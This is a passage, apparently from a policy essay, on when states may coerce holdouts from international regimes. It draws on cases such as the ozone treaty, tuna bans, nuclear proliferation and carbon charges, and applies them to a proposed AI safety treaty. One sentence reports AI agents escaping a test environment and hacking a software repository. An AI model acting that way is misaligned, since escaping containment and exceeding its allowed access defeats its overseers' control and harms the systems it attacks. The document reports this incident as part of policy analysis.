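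If sanctions have an end date, the members who want to continue them have to win a new vote. The Security Council's sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s had no end date, so a single permanent member could prevent the Council from lifting them.

In an emergency there may be no time for a hearing. If the holdout were about to send samples of a virus to secret sites, the forty might have to stop the shipment first and present their evidence within days. Review and compensation would then matter more, because they would be the holdout's only protection against a false alarm.

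A holdout that receives all these safeguards has still not consented to the regime. It may get a fair hearing, lose, and remain under penalties that it rejects. The safeguards reduce the risk that members will coerce the wrong state or exploit a state that they may rightly coerce. This strengthens the members' claim that coercion is permissible, but it does much less to establish that they have authority over the holdout.

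### Consent in advance

Suppose the forty ask the Security Council to approve their penalties and a permanent member vetoes them. Buchanan and Keohane call an institution exclusively legitimate if nobody else may act without its permission. They think the Council is legitimate but not exclusively so. It repeatedly failed to stop mass killing, as in Rwanda in 1994, and the veto is unlikely to be reformed. They argue that it is therefore permissible to create a better institution for such decisions if it has a reasonable chance of working and an acceptably low risk of doing harm.

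In 2004 they were willing to let a coalition of democracies decide when the Council was blocked, but by 2011 they had become sceptical. Excluded powers such as China and Russia would probably see the coalition as a hostile alliance. They might refuse to let its aircraft cross their territory, put pressure on their allies, or stop cooperating on trade and climate change. The forty would face the same danger if they tried to enforce their rules against a major power's wishes.

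Buchanan and Keohane preferred to obtain consent beforehand, through a "precommitment regime". A democratic government signs a contract that authorises chosen states to intervene on its territory if, for example, a military coup overthrows it. The government signs on behalf of its people, so officers who seize power cannot cancel the contract, though a legitimate government can do so at any time. The Security Council can also annul it by a vote of nine of its fifteen members, without a veto. The guarantors, the states that promise to intervene, must accept scrutiny before and after they act.

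A regime for a global public good could borrow this idea. A state that was still following the rules could agree that, if inspectors later found a forbidden virus in its laboratory, named members could seal the laboratory or keep money the state had deposited. The state would then have specifically consented to what those members did.

But if the state could cancel at any time, it could withdraw the day before it broke the rules. A contract that bound it for ten years would prevent this, though Buchanan and Keohane expected most states to regard an irrevocable contract as inconsistent with sovereignty. Buchanan and Keohane also acknowledged that the guarantors might fail to act.

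Precommitment helps least with a state that will not sign. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that in some cases other governments could make signing a condition of recognising a new state or admitting it to a valuable trade agreement. A new state that needs recognition has little choice but to sign, so its signature would be poor evidence that its people wanted the contract. An established country with its own markets and laboratories can refuse to sign, and members who want to stop it will then have to justify coercing it without its consent.

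## What happened when regimes coerced outsiders?

Governments have coerced reluctant states over ozone-destroying chemicals, tuna, the slave trade, nuclear weapons and carbon emissions. These five well-known cases show what made governments give way, and whether the states applying the pressure had offered terms worth accepting. They are not a representative sample, and several of the targets had signed some agreement before they refused.

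### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol included trade penalties for countries that stayed out. UNEP's *Article 4* reproduces the amended terms, which required members to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-members in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in January 1993. Members also had to ban non-members' products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and consider banning goods made with them, such as electronics. In 1993 members dropped the idea of this second ban as unworkable, since no one can tell from a finished circuit board which solvent was used to clean it.

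A non-member could escape the bans without signing if it supplied data and a meeting of the members found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and trade rules. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* includes a 1992 decision on applying this exemption to Colombia. The bans therefore targeted the chemicals more than the failure to sign. Article 4 also treats a member that rejects the limits on a newer chemical as an outsider for that chemical, so founding members could face the same bans.

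China and India at first stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol because they thought the countries that had damaged the ozone layer should pay for the substitute chemicals. Rich countries had used most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, while few Chinese or Indian households yet owned a refrigerator. The treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply but no dependable funding. In June 1990 the members agreed on a fund to cover the extra costs, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty.

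These two countries had known about the ban since 1987 but joined only after the others offered to pay, which suggests that money mattered more to them than the ban. Trade probably mattered more in South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators and joined in 1992 without depending on the fund. Diplomatic reasons kept Taiwan from joining, but it followed the limits anyway, partly to protect its exports.

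Many rich countries needed neither a threat nor a payment. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that cutting American use of the chemicals would cost the country $21 billion and bring it almost $1.4 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country did the same. Chemical companies also expected to profit from the substitutes.

World consumption of the chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol has fallen by about 99 per cent. Nobody can say how much of that fall the threat of trade bans achieved, because most states joined before the bans could hurt them, and a successful threat leaves little evidence. The members combined the threat with money, extra time and a way to comply without joining, and the holdouts they most needed gave in after the money arrived. Montreal therefore doesn't show that trade penalties work without payments.

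### Atlantic tuna

It is easier, at least on paper, to exclude outsiders from a fishery than from the ozone layer. Article 8(4) of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 reserves access to a managed high-seas stock for states that belong to the organisation managing it or agree to apply its rules. In return, Article 8(3) requires the organisation to admit any state with a real interest in the fishery, without discrimination. But only about ninety states have joined the agreement, and it cannot by itself bind the rest. Those states still have a general duty under the law of the sea to cooperate in conserving fish, but that duty is much vaguer than a quota.

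The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) had already found another way to put pressure on outsiders, by restricting trade in their fish. In a resolution, ICCAT (1994) planned to ask non-members to cooperate, review their conduct every year, and recommend trade restrictions against those that had not changed. The restrictions had to be non-discriminatory and consistent with the members' other legal obligations.

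The targets were Belize, Honduras and Panama, all of which let foreign owners register ships under their flags for a fee. Patrols had sighted ships from Belize and Honduras in the Mediterranean during the closed season, when bluefin tuna spawn. Belize did not answer the commission's requests, and Honduras gave a limited response but took no action, so ICCAT (1996) told members to ban bluefin imports from both. The ban took effect in August 1997. Panama had replied several times and said it had adopted a resolution to correct its ships' behaviour, but it was still exporting large amounts of bluefin to Japan. ICCAT (1996) gave it until January 1998 to prove it had changed.

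None of the three governments seems to have argued that the limits were wrong. They were earning fees from ship owners who wanted to avoid quotas, so at most they were free riding and helping others do the same for a fee. The penalty suited them well because one member, Japan, controlled the market. NOAA (1997), the American government's ocean agency, reported that Japan imported about 90 per cent of the world's bluefin catch. The United States bought no Atlantic bluefin from the three countries, and its ban was meant partly to support Japan's.

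Panama joined the commission in December 1998. It stopped registering bluefin vessels for the area, cut its registry to 85 ships with an international fishing licence, and refused to validate the documents that exporters needed. ICCAT (1999) lifted the ban, although it still had evidence that some Panamanian ships were breaking the rules. Honduras joined in January 2000 and sharply reduced its tuna fleet, and ICCAT (2001) lifted that ban too. According to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, the Honduran registry required fishing vessels to submit an affidavit promising not to catch tuna. Belize joined in 2005.

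There was no fund to persuade these countries, so the penalty explains more of the result than it does in the ozone case. DeSombre (2005), in *Fishing under Flags of Convenience*, likewise found that excluding ships from markets had led some flag states to join agreements and others to stop their ships from fishing. But many owners moved their ships to another flag. ICCAT later found evidence that many had done so to evade its rules and trade measures, and began to act against individual vessels as well as states.

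The procedure met the standards discussed for institutions that coerce outsiders fairly well. The three countries received requests, a formal warning in 1995 and a clear way to end the ban. ICCAT later wrote into its rules that trade restrictions should be fair, transparent and a last resort. NOAA (1996) described a new rule that also penalised members. They had to repay any catch above their quota, could lose at least 125 per cent of the excess for repeated violations, and could finally face import bans. In 1999 ICCAT recommended such a ban against Equatorial Guinea, a member.

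The terms of membership were less generous, because the older members had divided most of the catch among themselves based on past fishing. Coercing the three outsiders had worked, but the members were doing most of the damage. For 2007 the commission allowed 29,500 tonnes of bluefin from the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, about twice what its scientists advised, and the scientists estimated that fleets caught around 61,000. The stock began to recover only after the members cut the quota to 12,900 tonnes in 2011 and enforced it better.

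### British warships and Brazilian slavers

Britain used force against Brazil on behalf of enslaved Africans, whom neither government represented. In return for recognising Brazil's independence, Britain had obtained a treaty in 1826 that would make the slave trade illegal in 1830 and treat Brazilians who took part as pirates. Brazil passed its own law against the trade in 1831 but barely enforced it. In March 1845 Brazil ended an older agreement that had allowed British warships to search its ships.

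Parliament responded in August with the Aberdeen Act, which let the navy seize suspected Brazilian slave ships and bring them before British courts. The British government claimed that the piracy clause of 1826 gave it this right. Brazil made a respectable legal argument in reply, that its promise to treat the trade as piracy did not give foreign courts jurisdiction over Brazilian ships in peacetime. But the Brazilian government was also protecting coffee planters who wanted more slaves and merchants who grew rich by supplying them.

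For five years the seizures did not reduce the trade. Traders landed about 20,000 enslaved Africans in Brazil in 1845 and about 60,000 in 1848. In June 1850 British warships began entering Brazilian ports and burning slave ships there, and one exchanged fire with the fort at Paranaguá. Brazil's parliament passed a much tougher law in September, and this time the government enforced it. The number of Africans landed fell from about 54,000 in 1849 to 23,000 in 1850, 3,300 in 1851 and fewer than 1,000 in 1852.

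Historians disagree about how much credit the navy deserves. Some Brazilian politicians already wanted to end the trade because they feared slave revolts and resented the merchants to whom many planters owed money. People also blamed slave ships for a yellow fever epidemic that reached Rio de Janeiro around the end of 1849. After several years of record imports, planters could manage for a while without new slaves. These conditions made it easier for the government to give way, but they do not easily explain why it acted within weeks of the attacks on its ports, after failing to enforce its own law for nineteen years.

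Britain would have accepted a new treaty with joint courts, but it offered Brazil little to make up for the planters' losses. Its own conduct was inconsistent. In 1846 Parliament began to remove the extra duty on slave-grown sugar, so the British bought more of what slaves in Brazil produced while their navy chased the ships carrying slaves there. Britain also sent many of the Africans it freed to its Caribbean colonies as indentured labourers.

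Success matters to legitimacy here because force must be necessary to be legitimate. Decades of treaties and years of seizures at sea had failed, so Britain could say in 1850 that it had tried milder measures and that tens of thousands of people a year were suffering because of the delay. Brazil's argument about jurisdiction would have meant little to a person aboard a slave ship. This supports a permission to stop the ships, but it does not give Britain authority over Brazil. Britain did not gain either by winning, since the people on board would have had the same claim to rescue if the traders had outrun the navy.

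The evidence in this case was also unusually clear. A naval officer who found hundreds of chained people below deck could see the harm directly, while an inspector in a laboratory might have to estimate its probability.

### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had tested a weapon before 1967. Any other state that joins must do so without nuclear weapons. India refused because it considered this division discriminatory, and Pakistan refused because India did. Israel has never joined or confirmed that it has the bomb. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

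The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered outsiders help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Those five still have their weapons, and joining would have required India to accept permanent inferiority to China. Almost all other states still joined, mostly because they had no weapons programme to give up, wanted their neighbours to stay without nuclear weapons, or relied on an ally's protection.

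Pressure on the others has depended much more on who they were than on whether they had joined.

| State | Relation to the treaty | Main pressure | Warheads in 2025, by outside estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | Export controls after its 1974 test; US sanctions in 1998, mostly lifted by 2001 | About 180 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | US sanctions at various times, mostly lifted in 2001 | About 170 |
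| Israel | Never joined | Very little from the United States since 1969 | About 90 |
| North Korea | Announced withdrawal in 2003 | UN sanctions since its 2006 test, covering most of its exports by 2017 | About 50 |
| Iran | Party since 1970 | UN and US sanctions; Israeli and American attacks in 2025 and 2026 | None known |

India eventually got better terms outside the treaty than anyone had offered it to join. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the leading nuclear exporters formed a group to restrict sales. In 2008, at American urging, the group allowed its members to sell India civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections of some Indian reactors. Pakistan received no such exemption. The United States had lifted most of its sanctions on both countries soon after the September 2001 attacks, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

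Counting only the states that built bombs makes pressure look less effective than it was. In the 1970s the United States made South Korea abandon a secret nuclear weapons programme by threatening to withhold loans and military support, and it stopped Taiwan in a similar way. The threats worked because both depended on the United States for their defence, much as Panama depended on the Japanese market. North Korea was harder to pressure because it had China next door and was willing to let its population suffer.

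Iran is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes the force used against it especially awkward for the treaty's defenders. Under a 2015 agreement, it cut its stock of enriched uranium by about 98 per cent in return for sanctions relief. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, when inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran broke the deal's limits one by one from 2019, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

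In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to cooperate with an investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there nine days later. Both governments claimed self-defence, but neither could point to an imminent nuclear attack, and the Security Council had not authorised the strikes. Israel, which is not a party to the treaty, has now bombed nuclear sites in three countries that were parties, Iraq, Syria and Iran. Israel and the United States began a larger war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in June to end it.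 American strikes resumed on 8 July, and Trend's *Iran says locations linked to aggression will become legitimate targets* described the escalation as continuing on 30 November.

The bombing wrecked much of Iran's nuclear programme, but it also ended most of the inspections. Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* describes a confidential IAEA report of November 2026. Since June 2025 inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant. They could not verify what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. They also did not know the exact location of a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they had been due to visit on the day the bombing began. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’* reports that the agency's director had said this uranium could be enough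 for up to ten bombs.

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance* notes that new sanctions are unlikely because China and Russia can veto them. It also quotes Iran's deputy foreign minister complaining that his country's enemies had bombed inspected sites and then used the disruption as a "pretext". This is a good answer to the charge that Iran has blocked access since the attacks, but it does not address the earlier charge about the uranium traces, which the board had upheld before the bombing.

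Iran was still a party to the treaty on 23 November 2026, when its foreign ministry said it had received no decision to withdraw, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*. But parliament has drafted withdrawal bills. Outlook India's *Iran Reaffirms NPT Commitment As Hardliners Push For Nuclear Bomb* quotes one member who thought that if Iran changed its policy, it should build a bomb before leaving the treaty. The former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian disagrees in Tabnak's *We Must Not Fall into the Trap of Building an Atomic Bomb* (2026). He accepts that the non-proliferation regime applies double standards but argues that leaving could expose Iran to more attacks before it had a weapon to deter them.

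Iran joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, stopped short of building a bomb and was attacked twice, while neighbouring Pakistan stayed out, built a bomb and has kept it. The comparison leaves out much about the two countries' foreign policies, but a government deciding whether to join a similar regime could conclude that membership offers poor protection. The attackers had also spent decades tolerating or arming states that rejected the treaty, which weakens the claim that the attacks enforced it.

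### Carbon, and pressure from the other side

Since 1 January 2026, companies that import steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen or electricity into the European Union have owed a charge for the carbon released in producing them. The charge is based on the carbon price European producers pay, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. The EU says the 2023 regulation behind the charge is compatible with trade law because it treats foreign and domestic producers alike. Russia challenged it at the World Trade Organization in 2025.

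Unlike Nordhaus's uniform tariff, the charge does not require other governments to join anything. A foreign steelmaker can lower it by polluting less, whatever its government thinks. But India objects that Europe is making poorer countries pay a similar carbon price although they did much less to cause global warming. The EU gives the poorest exporters no general exemption and plans to keep most of the revenue instead of returning it to them. It was more accommodating when the United States complained, promising in an August 2025 trade deal to seek more flexibility in how it applied the charge.

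It is too early to measure the results of Europe's carbon charge on imports. The charge covers only a small part of the emissions in 2026 and rises until 2034, and importers do not start buying certificates for 2026 goods until February 2027. Turkey passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for a carbon market, and China has extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium. The European charge gave both countries another reason to price carbon, since a price paid at home keeps the money there, but they had started planning carbon markets before it.

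In shipping, a powerful state used coercion to block a new regime. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved the draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. According to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027*, the framework would combine tightening fuel standards with a price on emissions, and would cover the large ocean-going ships that produce over 85 per cent of the industry's emissions. The money raised would reward cleaner ships and help vulnerable countries. Ships from states that rejected the rules would still have to meet them in the ports of states that accepted them, so the framework would also put some pressure on outsiders.

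Before the October 2025 vote on adopting the framework, the United States threatened supporting governments with port fees, visa restrictions on ships' crews and sanctions on officials. Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

Opponents gave several reasons for rejecting the framework. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, reports the American view that it was a global carbon tax that consumers would end up paying. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* adds the objection that cleaner fuels were expensive and unavailable, and reports that a group of oil producers demanded that the rules not widen inequalities between nations. Some of these are honest objections to the terms, and states with large fleets might have hesitated without any threat, so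 we cannot tell from the vote how many governments changed sides out of fear.

Later events suggest that some did. In spring 2026, when no final vote was due, 59 states backed the framework as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it. According to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*, researchers at University College London who favour the framework counted five countries that had switched back to supporting it, ten that had moved from abstention to support, and only two that had moved the other way. But The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* found the same basic split in September, and talks in late November also failed. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reports that on 4 December the IMO put off adoption until October 2027. A weaker version may replace the original by then. Tuvalu, a Pacific state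 that rising seas may make uninhabitable, has threatened to go to the International Court of Justice.

The American threats achieved their immediate aim about as well as ICCAT's import bans did, so success cannot be what made either legitimate. Both relied on access to a market that other countries needed. Supporters of the framework can hardly object to that kind of pressure in general, since many of them defend the European carbon charge. They have a stronger objection to what the United States was punishing. Panama could end the tuna ban by controlling its ships, but a government facing American port fees could avoid them only by changing its vote. Votes cast under such a threat are poor evidence of what governments want, and an international regime that settles its rules by voting cannot function well if its strongest member can penalise the others for disagreeing.

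## When would coercing holdouts from an AI safety regime be justified?

The American threats over shipping worked because many governments needed access to American ports. An AI safety regime would be vulnerable to similar pressure because the states with the leading AI companies are among the hardest to coerce.

### AI diplomacy at the end of 2026

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a state or company may build. The nearest thing to a common position is the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the most capable models of the day), which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026. About twenty countries and the European Union endorsed it, including Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call asks companies to accept mandatory testing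 before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds. The call is not binding and does not define these thresholds.

The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the call does not openly propose slowing AI development. The call followed several alarming incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, a report in Albanian, lists the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Britain among the countries that had not signed.

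At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Xi instead urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

The US and China have agreed on smaller steps, none of which limits what either country may build. In September they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing models before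 release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said after the Shenzhen meeting that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

The United States and China would be the most important holdouts from a regime formed now by the countries behind the September call. If those two formed a regime instead, every other country would have to decide whether to join on their terms. The most complete draft agreement assumes that the two powers will join first.

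### A draft treaty with two founders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) in November 2025. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI with such superhuman abilities that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its aim is to prevent anyone from building such AI until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

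The draft limits training, in which a model learns from data, by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. States may train models freely up to 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft bans larger training runs, with exceptions for such things as medical technology, and bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model. MIRI's *Summary* notes that about thirty models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4, so the 10²⁴ limit is less than a tenth of what GPT-4 needed.

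Members also have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might have roughly that many. The draft also restricts research that would make training much more efficient. It bars non-members from having large chip clusters at all, and members promise to help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop non-members from developing superintelligence.

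An Executive Council governs the treaty. Its initial members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. The Council can amend the treaty without the consent of the other states in it, so those states accept in advance any changes the two founders later agree on.

Article XII deals with states that try to build superintelligence, whether or not they have joined. Members normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail or there is no time for them, any member may take "Protective Actions", such as sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The member must have credible evidence, and its action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. It must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow the government.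 The Council then reviews the action.

A definition in Article II makes these powers much broader by presuming that anyone who exceeds the draft's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A non-member that trained a slightly oversized model to translate languages could therefore face measures designed for a threat to humanity, including an air strike, unless it could disprove the presumption.

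Members can't remove a holdout's legal protection by agreeing among themselves that their actions count as self-defence. They can promise one another not to retaliate, and Article XII contains such a promise. Unlike a holdout, a state that joins has to some extent consented to Protective Actions on its own territory, as in Buchanan and Keohane's precommitment contracts.

### Market access, sabotage and rivalry

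Governments that cannot persuade the United States or China to sign a treaty could still decide which AI products to admit to their own markets. LaForge and Orr proposed such conditional market access in 2026. A company that wanted customers in Germany or Canada, for example, would have to meet safety conditions there even if its own government had signed nothing. Like Europe's carbon charge, this would target dangerous conduct rather than the refusal to join.

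In a post about states that stay out of its agreement, MIRI suggests that members take the harsher step of banning imports of AI services developed in non-member countries. Companies there might otherwise undercut members' companies by neglecting safety. The ban would penalise even careful companies if their governments had not signed, and it would shield members' companies from competition.

Conditional access is easier to justify, since a government may normally keep unsafe products off its market if it treats foreign and domestic sellers alike. But it only influences developers who want to sell something, and a military laboratory needs no foreign customers. A commercial developer might also cause a disaster before it had a product, and Scher and colleagues argue that regulators must act before anyone trains a dangerous system.

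*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that great powers restrain each other through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, covertly at first and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think great powers are already more or less in this position. They want governments to make the threat clear enough that nobody has to carry it out.

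This kind of deterrence needs no treaty, so it could work on a state that would never sign one. But a state that fears domination has the most reason to attack the project that is most likely to succeed. A careful laboratory close to a breakthrough would be a more tempting target than a reckless one far behind. Each government would also decide for itself when its rival had gone too far. The argument from danger supports stopping projects that put people at serious risk, and a project can be close to winning without doing that.

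Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more cautious about deterrence in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that a race to build AI as capable as humans would make catastrophes more likely, partly by destabilising the nuclear balance. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They favour international cooperation, supplemented at most by carefully designed deterrence. If they are right that a lead would bring less power than governments expect, rivals have less reason to race or to sabotage each other.

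The United States already denies chips to China, but to protect its own lead rather than to enforce a common rule. On 16 November 2026 it tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the customer is a company headquartered in the United States. Trump suggested that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Two Chinese ministries opposed the new rules, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

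US chip export controls apply to Chinese laboratories regardless of how safe they are. They also covered Singapore, even though it had endorsed a call for international oversight eight weeks earlier. The United States may be free to withhold chips it has not promised to supply, but it can hardly describe the controls as enforcing an international limit on AI while it opposes having one. A future regime that used similar controls against holdouts would have to convince them that complying would end the controls.

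### Whose estimate of the risk?

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They cite Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent. They also cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who gave a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, said AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing the human race by the end of the decade.

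Many experts give lower figures. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues themselves cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task, while the other 62 per cent put the chance below 10 per cent. In a forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, the median was 0.38 per cent.

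All these people were estimating the danger from AI in general, often over many years. Before members attack a data centre, they need to know how much danger that data centre adds. By 2025 about thirty models had used more than ten times the computing power the draft allows, and none had caused a catastrophe. So a state that trains one more model just above the limit is not imposing a 10 per cent risk of extinction, even if Amodei is right about AI as a whole.

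Scher and colleagues have good reasons for setting the limit low. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in three years' time would be as capable as one trained with 27 times as much today. Progress can also come in jumps, and nobody knows at what scale a model would become dangerous. But a low limit leaves a wide margin of safety, so a small breach is unlikely to be dangerous in itself. It should be treated like driving slightly over a speed limit, which deserves a fine but not the punishment for attempted murder.

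Members can sometimes avoid a dispute over the risk by using the holdout's own estimate. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think such leaders would be far too optimistic, but even a 5 per cent chance amounts to 400 million expected deaths. If the leaders' country had 50 million people, more than 99 per cent of those deaths would be abroad.

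That government cannot rely on Klosko's objection that nobody may simply impose their own estimate of a risk on others, but a government whose scientists honestly think the risk is one in a million can. Members could therefore begin by asking a holdout to publish its own assessment of the risk. This is a small demand, and a state's duty under customary international law to prevent serious harm abroad arguably requires such an assessment anyway.

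### Four holdouts

Whether coercion is justified depends heavily on what the holdout is doing, as four hypothetical states illustrate. In all four cases, the regime's terms are reasonably fair and its founders obey the same limits.

| Holdout | Main argument for pressure | Measures it could support | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has few advanced chips | Fair play, weakly | Help with costs; refusal to sell large clusters | Methods that make small clusters dangerous, or a decision to host foreign developers |
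| Has large clusters but refuses inspection | Danger | A halt to chip sales, then trade penalties | Specific evidence of a prohibited project |
| Exceeds the limits because it thinks the risk small | Danger | Loss of chips and markets, with heavier sanctions for larger runs | Evidence about the particular model, or the state's own estimate |
| Great power racing ahead | Danger | Loss of chips and equipment; sabotage in an extreme case | Estimates of both the catastrophe and the war that force might cause |

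**A state with few chips** can do little harm by staying out. Suppose its largest cluster has 16 H100s, the most that the draft allows outside monitored facilities. Running at half their maximum speed, they would take four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Even a government that thinks superintelligence would certainly kill everyone has little to fear from that cluster today. But if training methods improved at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, in two years the same cluster could train an equally capable model in under six months, and members would then have reason to ask more of the state.

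MIRI expects small countries to hesitate partly because they fear the cost of monitoring, which would be large relative to their economies. Members can remove this objection for less than it would cost to punish these countries. Under the draft, the Council's members pay for the regular budget, and MIRI wants richer members to offer technical help and access to supervised computers. Fair play might require a small state to contribute something, but its share would be small because it has no dangerous development to give up.

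A holdout state could become dangerous by offering a refuge for prohibited AI work. MIRI worries that companies in member countries might secretly move research to unmonitored places, and that a few expert researchers could make a large difference to a foreign project. A government that sold such protection would resemble Panama when it registered tuna boats whose owners wanted to escape quotas. Trade penalties would then be fair if the state could end them by closing its territory to prohibited work.

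Refusing to sell large clusters to a holdout can be more than mere exclusion, because almost nobody else could supply them. Companies in the United States design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for producing them. If members controlled all these suppliers, their refusal could deny a hospital the computers it needed as effectively as a blockade. Members should therefore let non-members use supervised computers for medicine and other safe purposes.

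The ozone treaty exempted non-members from its trade bans if they met its limits. The MIRI draft proposes a similar arrangement for Taiwan, which could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections without becoming a party. Members could offer the same arrangement to any state that accepts the limits but objects to joining.

A state may refuse inspection only to protect trade secrets. Under the draft, a developer planning a training run above 10²² FLOP must show inspectors all its code and data. The agreement's technical body must then pass everything it receives to the United States and China. An Indian company would therefore be opening its work to the governments of its two strongest competitors. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away, but they could remember what they had read.

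Members nevertheless have a good reason to want inspectors inside a holdout's data centres. Scher and colleagues note that satellites can detect data centres with more than 10,000 H100s from their size, heat and power lines. Running at half speed, such a data centre could reach the draft's limit in a little over two days. Satellites could show that the state was able to break the rule, but not that it had.

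Members should first offer the holdout state inspectors from a neutral country, who would report only whether it was obeying the limits. If it refused them too, members could stop selling it chips, as a chemicals company may refuse to supply a customer who will not say what the chemicals are for. Trade penalties could follow if the state had enough computing power to endanger others. A higher estimate of the risk would justify demanding inspection sooner and at smaller facilities.

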